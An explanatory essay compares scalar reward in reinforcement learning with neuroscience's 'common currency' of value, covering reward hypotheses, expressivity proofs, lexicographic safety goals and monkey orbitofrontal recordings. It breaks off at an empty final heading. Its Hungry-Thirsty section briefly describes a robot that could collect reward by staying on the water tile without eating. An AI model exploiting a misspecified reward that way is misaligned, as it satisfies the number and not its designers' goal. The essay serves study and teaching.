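# Does the brain's "common currency" of value support building AI around a single reward?

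## What do "scalar reward" and "common currency" mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent acts in its environment and receives a number, the reward. Training pushes it towards the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Such agents have matched or beaten human players at backgammon, Go, chess and poker, as Silver and Sutton (2025) recount in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, and a variant that learns from human feedback is now a standard step in training language models.

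Neuroeconomics studies how brains make choices. One of its leading ideas is that the brain values different kinds of goods, such as an apple and an hour of free time, on a single scale and then picks the one with the higher value. Neuroeconomists call that scale a common currency.

Scalar reward and common currency both reduce many wants to one number, but "reward" and "value" mean different things in AI and neuroscience. One argument is that if evolution produced a single scale in the brain, perhaps engineers can build an AI around a single reward. People who doubt that the brain has such a scale can draw the opposite conclusion. Whether either inference works depends a good deal on how the two fields define these words.

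### A robot that needs food and water

Take, for example, the Hungry-Thirsty domain, a small test world that Singh, Lewis and Barto devised in 2009. A simulated robot moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. According to *LiveTune* (2023), once the robot has drunk, it has a 10% chance at each later step of becoming thirsty again, and then it must return to the water. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) uses a version in which eating stops the robot's hunger for one step and earns a reward of 1. Nothing else, including drinking, earns any reward.

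The **reward** is that 1 or 0. Neuroscientists often call the juice or money itself the reward, but in reinforcement learning the word means the number. Choosing that number is called reward specification. What designers reward can differ from what they want. *LiveTune* measures the robot's success by how many of 200 steps it spends not hungry. A designer might add a reward for drinking to help the robot. But if every drink earned as much reward as a meal, the robot could collect plenty of reward by staying on the water tile and never eating.

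A **policy** is the robot's rule for acting. It gives the probability that the robot takes each action in each state it could be in. The best policy here is to head for the water when thirsty and for the food otherwise.

The **return** is the total reward from some moment onwards. Researchers usually discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, each extra step of delay reduces a reward's contribution by a tenth. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts.

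**Value** is the return that the robot can expect, on average, from a given state if it follows a given policy:

V(s) = the expected Gₜ, starting from state s

There is a matching quantity for actions: the return to expect from taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards.

Suppose the robot is thirsty and standing on the water tile, and the food is three moves away. For simplicity, suppose also that only the first meal counts and that thirst doesn't return on the way. If the robot drinks, walks and eats, its rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If it leaves without drinking, it can't eat when it reaches the food. So drinking has a value of 0.66 even though its reward is zero, and a well-trained robot will drink.

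At the start of training the robot doesn't know any of these values. Many algorithms estimate them and then correct the estimates with a **reward prediction error**, the gap between what the robot predicted and what it now has reason to expect:

δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

The prediction error is the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the old estimate. Suppose the robot estimates the value of being thirsty on the water tile at 0.2, which is too low, but correctly values the state just after a drink at 0.9³, or about 0.73. When it drinks, the reward is 0 and the discounted value of the new state is 0.9 × 0.73, or about 0.66, so the prediction error is 0.66 − 0.2 = 0.46. The algorithm then raises the old estimate by a fraction of the error. If that fraction is a tenth, the estimate rises from 0.2 to about 0.25. The error is positive even though the drink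 brought no reward, because the robot can now expect more future reward than it had estimated.

Some algorithms skip value estimates altogether and adjust the policy directly. They still need a reward to tell them which way to adjust it.

### One number or a list

The reward in this example is a **scalar**, a single number. A designer could instead send the robot a **vector** reward, a list with one number for each objective. If drinking matters for its own sake, the reward could be (1, 0) for a meal and (0, 1) for a drink.

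To turn the list into a single number, the designer has to decide how much a drink counts against a meal. Researchers call this step scalarisation, and the usual method is a weighted sum. Suppose one policy yields 100 meals and 20 drinks, and another yields 90 meals and 50 drinks. If a drink counts for half a meal, the first policy scores 110 and the second 115. If a drink counts for a fifth of a meal, the scores are 104 and 100, and the order flips. The weight works as an exchange rate between food and water. With a vector reward, somebody still has to choose the trade-off, but the learner receives the two quantities separately, and the trade-off can change later without losing the record of each.

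"A single reward" can mean that the designer measures one thing, such as meals, or that the agent receives one number, whatever went into it. Silver and Sutton describe a health assistant whose user asks to get fitter. A neural network takes in the user's heart rate, sleep and step count and outputs one number for the assistant to maximise. That number is a scalar reward in the technical sense, even though it draws on several signals.

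A scalar reward is also compatible with having more than one need. The Hungry-Thirsty robot is rewarded only for eating, but it still drinks when thirsty because it can't eat until it does.

### Two hypotheses about reward

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the **reward hypothesis**. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) quotes his statement of it, in which everything people mean by "goals and purposes" can be understood as trying to make the total of a "received scalar signal" as large as possible on average. In the terms above, the hypothesis is that for any goal, there is some reward such that pursuing the goal amounts to maximising expected return.

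The reward hypothesis is a claim about what rewards can express. It doesn't imply that an agent will learn anything, or that the right reward is easy to find. Bowling and colleagues work out the conditions a set of preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than simply affirming or refuting it.

They also point out that "received" is ambiguous. The agent could work out the reward from its own observations, or an outside observer could supply it. For an AI system, that observer can be the designer. An animal has no designer to supply its reward, so if it learns from a scalar reward, something inside the animal has to turn food and water into that scalar.

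The **reward-is-enough hypothesis**, which Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed in *Reward is Enough* (2021), is newer and bolder. Under this hypothesis, intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" (quoted in a reply by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, *Scalar reward is not enough*, 2021), meaning that they exist because they help an agent collect reward from its environment. These abilities include perception, language, social intelligence and general intelligence. The idea is roughly the same as in the gridworld, but on a far larger scale. A simple goal in a complicated environment may require many skills, so an agent that gets very good at collecting one reward would have to learn them. In one of Silver's examples, a squirrel that maximises its survival time would need to see, climb and remember where it put its nuts.

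The reward in this hypothesis is a scalar. The short statement of the hypothesis doesn't specify this, but Vamplew and colleagues confirmed it by going through the paper. Silver and his co-authors define reward as a scalar observation and say that such a signal can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", along with different attitudes to risk and to delay. They regard scalar reward as the general problem and learning with several explicit objectives as a solution for special cases. Vamplew and colleagues consider the scalar to be the special case, because a single number is a list of length one.

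Bowling and colleagues separate the two hypotheses, which are easy to confuse. A reward can express a goal without being enough to teach a program to achieve it. For example, a reward of 1 for a correct proof of a famous conjecture, and 0 for everything else, perfectly expresses the goal of proving it. But a program that began by typing at random would almost certainly never receive the 1, and it would learn nothing from an endless run of zeros.

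Getting from the reward hypothesis to a conclusion about building AI requires a further premise about what intelligence is. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Bowling and colleagues point out that if all goals come down to reward, and intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. Someone who thinks intelligence involves more than achieving goals can accept the reward hypothesis without accepting this conclusion.

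### Economic value and the common currency

When a person picks option A over option B, economists infer that A has the higher value for that person, as *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making* explains. Choosing between chocolate and salad is harder than choosing between one piece of chocolate and two, because the person has to weigh taste, which favours the chocolate, against health, which may favour the salad. One way to do this is to put both options on a common scale. The glossary in *Representations of Value in the Brain* defines the value on such a scale as a combination of everything that makes a reward more or less desirable: its size, its probability, the delay before it arrives and the effort it takes.

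Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, trace the idea of an inner scale to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 and a puzzle about a coin game. The player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, doubling with each further toss. Each possible toss adds 50 cents to the average winnings, and there is no limit to the number of tosses, so the average winnings are infinite. Yet people won't pay even $10 to play. Bernoulli proposed that they go by the subjective worth of the money, which grows more slowly than the money itself.

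Economists mostly treat subjective worth as a convenient description. Milton Friedman gave the analogy of a skilled billiards player, who shoots as if he knew sophisticated geometry but may know none. Neuroeconomists, however, have generally assumed that subjective worth physically exists in the brain. Their stronger claim, the **common-currency hypothesis**, is that some neurons or brain regions represent the worth of different kinds of goods on one scale, and that the brain chooses by comparing these values.

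Hayden and Niv, who doubt the common-currency idea, define **economic value** as the worth of a specific item or outcome. It is a scalar, and it applies to any good, so food, water and free time all get a number in the same units. It is also cardinal, meaning that it gives amounts and not just a ranking. An orange might be worth 6 and an apple 3, and each has its number before anyone compares them.

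This research often refers to two regions at the front of the brain. The **orbitofrontal cortex** (OFC) covers the underside of the frontal lobes, just above the eye sockets. The **ventromedial prefrontal cortex** (vmPFC) is the lower part of the frontal lobes near the brain's midline. The two regions are adjacent, and researchers draw the border between them in different places. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* uses the combined label "vmPFC/OFC" when summarizing the work that links the area to a common currency. Researchers disagree about what the recordings and scans from these regions show.

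Hayden and Niv explicitly distinguish economic value from the V of reinforcement learning. Economic value is the worth of one item or event, which corresponds to R, a single reward. V is the expected sum of all the rewards to come. For the robot in the grid, R is the reward from this meal, while V covers this meal and every later one it can expect from its current position.

Hayden and Niv grant that an agent can add up rewards of different kinds only if those rewards are already on a common scale. It can't add three meals to two drinks without deciding what each is worth. To that extent, reinforcement learning does presuppose a common currency. But it need not take on everything that economists attach to the idea. Economic value should be transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Hayden and Niv think reinforcement-learning models don't necessarily commit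 to that.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) encounter the same presupposition in engineering when they ask how anyone might measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast in the same "currency". They count the reward hypothesis among the field's dogmas, but they recommend treating it with more nuance rather than dropping it.

Economic value doesn't match R exactly, as the thirsty robot shows. An economist who saw it go to the water before the food whenever it was thirsty would infer that water was then worth more to it, yet the reward for water is zero. The robot chooses by expected return, so the value an observer infers from its choices can include an item's later consequences as well as its immediate reward. This probably matters little in an experiment where a monkey gets a drop of juice and the trial ends. Outside the laboratory, what people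 choose nearly always has later consequences, and an observer would have a hard time separating their value from the immediate reward.

### Four claims

With the terms in place, the broad idea that "it all comes down to one number" splits into four claims.

| Claim | What it is about | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One reward can express any goal | What a reward can represent | A reasonable goal that no single reward captures |
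| 2. One reward is enough to produce intelligence | What learning can bring about | An ability that maximising one reward would not produce |
| 3. Brains use one scale of value | How animals and people choose | Choices that the brain makes without such a scale |
| 4. Designers should use one reward | What to build | A design with several rewards that is safer or easier to steer |

The first is the reward hypothesis, the second is the reward-is-enough hypothesis, and the third is the common-currency hypothesis. The fourth is advice, and it depends on both what people want from an AI system and the facts about rewards.

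Accepting one of these claims doesn't commit anyone to the others. Vamplew and colleagues accept claim 2 for some abilities, such as imitation, but dispute it for several others. They also argue that even if Silver and colleagues are right that a scalar reward could produce general intelligence, developers shouldn't use one, because the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour would be too high.

Experiments on the orbitofrontal cortex provide direct evidence only about claim 3. Getting from claim 3 to claim 4 requires another premise, such as that evolved solutions are a good guide for engineers, and that premise needs its own defence.

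## Can a single reward express every goal?

Claim 1, the reward hypothesis, is mostly mathematical. Once someone has defined "goal" and "reward", they can prove which goals a reward can express, and no brain recording could overturn the proof. Experiments can only test whether the definitions fit real people and animals.

Most of the proofs concern **Markov rewards**, which depend only on the current state, the current action and perhaps the next state. The Hungry-Thirsty robot has a Markov reward, because a meal earns 1 whatever the robot did earlier. A reward for eating three different foods in a day is not Markov unless the state includes a record of what the robot has already eaten.

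### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences and ask when numbers can represent them. A history is everything an agent has observed and done so far. A goal is a preference ordering over histories, and over gambles between histories, because an agent can rarely be sure what its actions will lead to. One policy is better than another if, from some moment onwards, the histories it tends to produce always rank higher under the goal. A reward expresses the goal if ranking policies by expected total reward gives the same order.

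Under these assumptions, they prove that a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in the 1940s when choices between gambles amount to maximising the average of a single number, called utility. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth, which concerns time.

| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
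|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Having no ranking of justice against mercy, not even a tie |
| Transitivity | An agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Preferring an apple to a banana, a banana to chocolate, and chocolate to an apple |
| Independence | If A beats B, a gamble between A and C beats the same gamble between B and C | Wanting at least an even chance of success and not caring about anything above that |
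| Continuity | If A beats B and B beats C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any added risk of catastrophe, however small, for any benefit |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier experience can weaken a preference about what comes next, but can't reverse it | Wanting curry tonight after pasta last night, and pasta after curry |

A person who only wants at least an even chance of success violates independence. This person is indifferent between certain success and a 50% chance, because both are good enough. Now suppose a coin toss comes first, and tails means certain failure. Certain success becomes a 50% chance, which is still good enough, but the 50% chance becomes 25%, which isn't. The person now prefers the first gamble, although the two gambles differ only in what follows heads, and the person was indifferent between those two options.

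Written in utilities, the axiom about time is:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Here t is one step of experience, A and B are two ways things might continue, and γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1. The experience at t multiplies the gap between A and B by γ(t), so it can shrink the gap but can't reverse it. But for someone who likes variety, last night's dinner does reverse it. This γ is the discount from the previous section, but it can vary between experiences. Bowling and colleagues cite an argument by Silviu Pitis that a constant discount can't capture every preference one might consider rational.

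A scalar reward can still express preferences that satisfy only the first four axioms. The designer can set the reward for each step to the amount by which that step raises the utility of the whole history. But this reward may depend on all of that history, so the agent, or whoever supplies the reward, would need to remember everything to compute it. If the preferences also satisfy the fifth axiom, the latest experience is enough to compute the reward.

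The numbers in these proofs have no meaning apart from the preferences. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of "7" means nothing until someone connects it to a preference between ways of behaving. Doubling every reward leaves the goal unchanged. So an animal could satisfy all five axioms and, like Friedman's billiards player, only behave as if it had such numbers in its head. The theorem guarantees that a suitable reward function exists mathematically, but it takes experiments to find out whether neurons encode one.

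### Putting safety strictly first

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory relies on continuity to represent preferences with a single number, but some plausible preferences violate it. Suppose a designer wants an agent never to accept extra risk of a catastrophe in exchange for anything else. With a scalar reward, the designer has to assign the catastrophe a number, such as −1,000,000. Let a good result be worth 10 and a poor one 1. A gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and otherwise a good result has an expected reward of about 9, so the agent prefers it to a poor result with no risk. A bigger penalty lowers the risk that the agent will accept, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

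This kind of preference is called **lexicographic** because it works like alphabetical order. The agent compares options by safety first and considers anything else only to break a tie. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that if preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, each option's utility can be written as a list of numbers compared in this way, even if the preferences don't satisfy continuity.

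*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends Hausner's result to agents that act over many steps. It shows that if one outcome is infinitely bad and preferences about everything else are ordinary, the reward must consist of exactly two numbers. One tracks the probability of staying safe, and the other tracks ordinary reward. In the paper's example, an agent has four moves left, and some squares carry a 10% chance of disaster. The agent gives up a high reward to take the safer route from one starting square, but goes for the reward from another, where both routes are equally risky.

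Giving up continuity has surprisingly few theoretical drawbacks. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with enough discounting, some fixed, non-random policy is still best from every starting state, as with a scalar reward. They concede that lexicographic goals suit only objectives that nobody would trade off, which may be less common in practice. They note that a scalar may be good enough when the designer knows the environment. For example, if the available policies differ in risk by at least one percentage point, a penalty of more than 100 times the largest possible gain ensures that the safer policy always scores higher. Designers need the second number when they don't know the size of the risks in advance.

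### A task that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, approached the problem from the designer's side. They imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learning agent who will maximise whatever reward she gives him. Alice might think of the task in three ways:

- a set of acceptable policies, with every other policy counting as unacceptable
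- an ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- an ordering of trajectories, meaning particular sequences of states and actions, such as "reach the goal in under thirty steps, or at least the halfway point in under twenty"

For each kind, they prove that there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward works. One such task is to move across a grid in any direction without changing course. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no Markov reward makes these four better than all the others.

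A smaller example from the same paper, restated here with a robot, shows why. The robot visits a hall and then a kitchen, and presses a red or a blue button in each. Its task is to press different colours in the two rooms. In the hall, the reward is a for red and b for blue. In the kitchen, it is c for red and d for blue.

| Hall | Kitchen | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | a + d |
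| Blue | Red | Yes | b + c |
| Red | Red | No | a + c |
| Blue | Blue | No | b + d |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. So whatever numbers Alice picks, the acceptable policies can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones.

Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to their fifth axiom, because the colour pressed in the hall reverses the preference in the kitchen. Alice can easily fix this by having the state record which button the robot pressed in the hall, then giving a reward of 1 in the kitchen for pressing the other colour. So the failure comes from the robot's missing memory, and fixing it doesn't require a vector reward.

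Abel and colleagues give another counterexample, in which the acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. This one seems less troubling. Bowling and colleagues rule it out by assuming that two policies are equally good if they always lead to the same histories.

Abel and colleagues tested how often such limits arise in small simulated environments, mostly with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But random sets of policies are not a sample of the tasks people want done, so these figures don't show how often designers would meet these limits in real projects.

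Abel and colleagues also found efficient algorithms that take a task and a fully specified finite environment and either produce a suitable reward or report that none exists. To use them, the designer has to know the environment. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

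Against Silver's weighted combinations of objectives, Vamplew and colleagues object that a weighted sum restricts the solutions an agent can find.

To see the restriction, suppose a robot delivers meals to two households, one in the north of a town and one in the south. It can follow one of three policies, each of which delivers a fixed number of meals to each household per day. Let w be the weight on a northern meal and 1 − w the weight on a southern one, with w between 0 and 1.

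| Policy | Meals north | Meals south | Weighted sum | Smaller total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North only | 10 | 0 | 10w | 0 |
| South only | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | 0 |
| Shared | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The shared policy scores 4 for every value of w. Since w and 1 − w add up to 1, at least one of them is a half or more, and serving only the household with that weight scores at least 5. So no weighting makes the shared policy the best choice. But someone who cares about the worse-served household each day would choose it, because either alternative gives one household nothing.

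In Vamplew and colleagues' terms, the shared policy lies in a concave region of the Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on one objective without a loss on another. On a graph of northern against southern meals, a straight line between the two one-sided policies passes through (5, 5). The shared policy, at (4, 4), lies below that line. A point in such a region never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights.

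The robot could get to (5, 5) by tossing a coin each morning and serving only the north on heads and only the south on tails. Both households would then average 5 meals a day, compared with 4 under the shared policy. Anyone who cares about long-run averages should prefer the coin toss, so for them it isn't a problem that the weighted sum doesn't select the shared policy. The objection matters only to someone who cares about what happens on each day.

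A scalar reward can express that person's preference too, as long as it isn't a weighted sum. At the end of each day, the designer could give the robot a reward equal to the smaller of the two totals. The shared policy would then earn 4, and the others, including the coin toss, would earn 0. The designer could also give the reward during the day, for each rise in the smaller total. After 3 deliveries north and 5 south, another northern delivery would earn 1 and another southern delivery would earn 0. This reward is Markov only if the state includes both running totals. If each total can range from 0 to 10, that multiplies the number of states by up to 121, which could make learning much slower.

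The preference about averages is harder to express. Someone who looks only at the worse-served household's average would score serving only the north or only the south at 0 and the coin toss at 5. But if the robot earns some reward for each day's deliveries, its expected reward from the coin toss is halfway between its rewards for the other two policies, so the coin toss can't beat both. This preference violates independence, and no scalar reward for what happens in a day can express it.

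Vamplew and colleagues are therefore right about weighted sums, but a weighted sum is only one kind of scalar reward. Their other mathematical example, lexicographic order, applies to scalar rewards of every kind, because no scalar can represent it in general.

Weighted sums remain common in practice. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) presents a method that combines reward terms linearly and fits the weights by asking people which behaviours they prefer. The terms are combined linearly partly for computational reasons, and designers can put any nonlinearity into the terms themselves. For the delivery robot, one term could be the smaller of the two totals. If the two totals were the only terms, no positive weights would fit the answers of someone who preferred the shared policy to both alternatives.

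### Comparing the alternatives

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an agent's goal. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, it checks whether the first method can produce every ranking of policies that the second can, in every finite environment.

Suppose an agent's reward is a vector, or list of numbers, and the agent adds up each component over an episode and then applies some function to the totals, such as taking the minimum. Subramani and colleagues prove that a single Markov reward can express exactly the same rankings, provided the designer may apply any function to its total. The designer chooses the reward so that every possible trajectory has a different total. The total then identifies the trajectory, and the function can assign it any score. The function may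 be very irregular, so probably no one would use this method. But it shows that, for goals about what happens within each episode, a list can't express more than a single number can.

The result doesn't carry over to goals about averages or probabilities across episodes. For example, if the goal is at least a 50% chance of success, a 90% chance is no better than a 50% chance. But a reward computed from individual trajectories has to make success worth more than failure, so it always ranks the 90% chance higher. Subramani and colleagues prove that no such reward can express this kind of threshold, but methods that apply a function to the average return can. They also show that some lexicographic orderings can't be expressed by any method that gives each policy a single score.

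The most expressive methods are hard to use. To express everything it can, one multi-objective method needs a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which is 400 rewards for an environment with 10 states and 4 actions. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no practical algorithm can optimise the methods at the top of their ordering in general. Each method lower in the ordering has goals it can't express. Linear temporal logic, in which designers write conditions with words like "always" and "eventually", can express some goals that Markov rewards can't. But a condition is either true or false of a trajectory, so in an environment without chance, linear temporal logic can't put three non-random policies in strict order, which Markov rewards can do.

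Abel and Ho's 2026 overview lists about a dozen such "goal languages" and likewise treats the choice as a trade-off between what a language can express and how easily an agent can compute with it. Their table rates average reward per step as more expressive than Markov reward. That rating is too generous if it means that average reward can express everything Markov reward can. Subramani and colleagues prove that each can express rankings that the other can't. Average reward, for example, can't capture differences that show up only early on, because they don't affect the long-run average. Abel and Ho also cite 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on goals such as keeping a total within a given range. In that work, the agent tracks what it has accumulated so far, much as the delivery robot needs its running totals.

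### Do the axioms apply to people?

Psychologists have long known that people's choices break von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, since a chess player who wants to win can still blunder. That seems fair, but they defend the theorem by assuming that the goals behind the behaviour satisfy the axioms.

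The presumption is easier to accept for transitivity than for completeness. A person who prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to chocolate and chocolate to an apple would probably agree, once someone pointed it out, that something had gone wrong. But someone who violates completeness by declining to rank happiness and justice may have made no mistake. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball. It has to be greater in some respect, such as length or mass, and the same may be true of happiness and justice. The economist Robert Aumann argued in 1962 that completeness is too much to expect of people.

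A designer with incomplete preferences can still write down a reward, and the agent will then behave as though every pair of outcomes had a ranking. The designer will never have considered some of those rankings.

Limits and quotas raise a similar disagreement. Engineers often ask an agent to maximise one reward while keeping the average of another above some floor. Bowling and colleagues show that such constrained goals can violate both independence and continuity, and conclude that they don't always fit their notion of "goals and purposes". One could equally conclude that the notion is too narrow. "Deliver as many meals as you can, but keep average fuel use under ten litres a day" sounds like a good goal, and companies often set goals like it.

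The theorem gives the conditions for a Markov reward to exist but does not establish whether a sensible person must meet them. Abel and colleagues argue in *Three Dogmas* that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and should first ask whether that is appropriate.

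## Does the brain compare goods on one scale of value?

Choices alone can't show whether any neurons represent the value of each good as a number. Recording from neurons can help, but a neuron may fire faster for better offers because of excitement, attention or a planned movement. The useful experiments are those in which a common scale predicts a result that these other explanations don't.

### Monkeys choosing between juices

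The best-known evidence comes from Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*. Monkeys chose between two juices offered in varying amounts, and the experimenters inferred an exchange rate from their choices. If a monkey offered one drop of juice A or three drops of juice B picks each about half the time, then a drop of A is worth three drops of B to that monkey. The experimenters can then express every offer in drops of B.

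They recorded 931 cells in the OFC, and the activity of 505 of them (54%) varied with the offer. The activity of fewer than 5% depended on where the juices appeared or on the movement the monkey made, so the cells weren't simply preparing a movement towards the better side.

Work since then sorts the relevant cells into three groups, which *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* describes. Offer value cells follow the value of one of the offers. Chosen value cells follow the value of whatever the monkey takes. Chosen juice cells follow only which juice it takes. For the monkey with the exchange rate of three to one, the values in drops of B would be:

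| Offer | Monkey takes | Offer value of A | Offer value of B | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 2 of B | A | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 drop of A or 6 of B | B | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 drops of A or 3 of B | A | 6 | 3 | 6 |

A chosen value cell should fire equally in the second and third rows, as a common scale of value would predict, even though the monkey gets six drops of B in one and two drops of A in the other.

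Offer value cells are weaker evidence of a single scale. The values of B in the table are 2, 6 and 3, which are also the numbers of drops, so a cell that followed only the amount of juice B would look like an offer value cell. This weakness matters because offer value cells are supposed to supply the input to the choice, while a cell can follow the chosen value only once the choice is, in effect, made.

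A later experiment avoided the problem by giving each juice a high or low action cost. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* describes recordings from 786 OFC neurons in two monkeys. Some offer value cells tracked the value of a particular juice, while others tracked the value of the offer at a particular cost, such as the low-cost offer, whichever juice it was. Counting drops can't explain the second kind of cell, because it has to treat one drop of A and three drops of B alike.

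The same researchers recorded from the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a nearby region of the frontal lobes, in the same animals. *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* reports that they found no offer values there and concluded that only the OFC's offer values reflected every attribute relevant to the choice.

### Food, faces and money in the scanner

Juices are all drinks, so a common scale for juices is much narrower than one for food, money and free time. Most of the evidence on such different goods comes from functional MRI studies of people, which measure blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity.

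*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) defends the common-currency hypothesis and summarises the evidence for it. Two regions stand out: the vmPFC and the ventral striatum, a structure deep in the brain with a large role in reward. Activity in both grows with the expected value of a good, whether that good is food, attractive faces, money, consumer items, social gains or even moral outcomes. This activity also predicts the rates at which people trade such goods against each other.

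Sripada cites a 2013 meta-analysis by Bartra, McGuire and Kable, which pooled the brain locations that separate fMRI experiments had linked to subjective value. Pooling guards against flukes in single studies, but it doesn't improve the resolution of the scans. Even the smallest unit of a scan contains a great many neurons, so some cells in a region could respond to food and others to money. The finding about exchange rates is stronger evidence for a common scale, because it links the response to one good to the response to another. Still, people presumably attend more to whatever they want more, and attention could produce much the same pattern.

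### Prices that change with the company

Hayden and Niv accept that OFC activity correlates with value but dispute that the correlation reveals a common scale. Their first objection is that the responses depend on what else is on offer. In a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, OFC neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. On a cardinal scale, an option's value should stay the same whatever the alternative. Hayden and Niv think such cells encode a preference, which is the result of comparing the options and so can't also be an input to that comparison.

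Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) argued the opposite in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, saying that the value of a juice in the OFC doesn't depend on which other juice is offered. Hayden and Niv acknowledge this result but say that most findings contradict it.

Part of the disagreement may come from **range adaptation**. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* explains that an offer value cell scales its response to the range of values available at the time. Suppose a cell's firing can rise by up to 20 spikes a second. If offers of juice A range in value from 0 to 4, an offer worth 4 adds 20 spikes a second. If they range from 0 to 8, the same offer adds only 10.

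Changing the range of offers did not change the monkeys' preferences between the juices. If the brain compared raw firing rates, widening the range of juice A would make every offer of A look worse, and the monkeys would drift towards juice B. The decision circuit must therefore somehow correct for the adaptation.

This is a decent reply to the objection that the cells only encode preferences, but it also implies that a firing rate of 10 spikes no longer stands for any particular value unless something else in the brain keeps track of the range. If the brain has a fixed scale, it isn't in the firing rate of any one of these cells.

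In theory, showing the options one after the other separates valuing from comparing. But Hayden and Niv point out that the response to the first option already reflects how likely the animal is to choose it, and that the response to the second tracks the difference in value between the two. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, also found many OFC neurons that encode this difference once the second option appears. Defenders of a common currency can reply that they would expect this, because subtraction requires two numbers on the same scale. To an observer, however, a signal for the difference in value looks much like a signal for how strongly the animal prefers one option.

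### What else the neurons might encode

Another possibility is that OFC cells encode which outcome is coming, such as a particular juice, rather than its value. Hayden and Niv cite a 2013 study by Klein-Flügge and colleagues that separated identity from value and found that OFC activity followed identity. When there are only a few options, such cells could easily be mistaken for value cells. Three options can be ranked by firing rate in six ways. One ranking rises with value and one falls with it, so a third of cells with arbitrary responses would seem to track value.

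That argument weakens quickly as the number of options grows. With four options the share is one in twelve, and with five it is one in sixty. The juice experiments vary the amounts of each juice, so chance orderings probably account for few of their cells.

Hayden and Niv also object that many OFC neurons have no relationship to value, that some fire less as value rises, and that prefrontal neurons typically respond to several variables at once, a property called **mixed selectivity**. Mixed selectivity makes dedicated "value neurons" seem implausible, but it doesn't rule out a common scale. A population of neurons can represent value even if no single neuron does, provided the cells that receive its signals weight and add them in the right way. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, cites recordings in which value, choice and expected outcome lay along separate dimensions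 of the combined activity of OFC neurons.

Attention, arousal and the vigour of movement are harder to separate from value, because they rise with it in nearly every experiment. Researchers can control for some of them, but covert attention has no outward sign. Hayden and Niv argue that the problem is more fundamental, because experimenters measure value through choices and anything that influences choice will therefore correlate with "value". They cite evidence that training people to attend to an item can make them prefer it, and that OFC activity changes with that preference, although the item's economic worth should be unchanged.

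Replying that attention really had raised the item's worth to that person would make value mean whatever makes people choose, and finding a neural signal for it would then tell us very little. Hayden and Niv call this the neuroeconomic relativity problem, since there is no outside reference point against which to check a value. But if no recording could distinguish a perfect value cell from a perfect preference cell, recordings can't show that the brain lacks value cells either.

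### Does 0.1 plus 0.1 equal 0.2?

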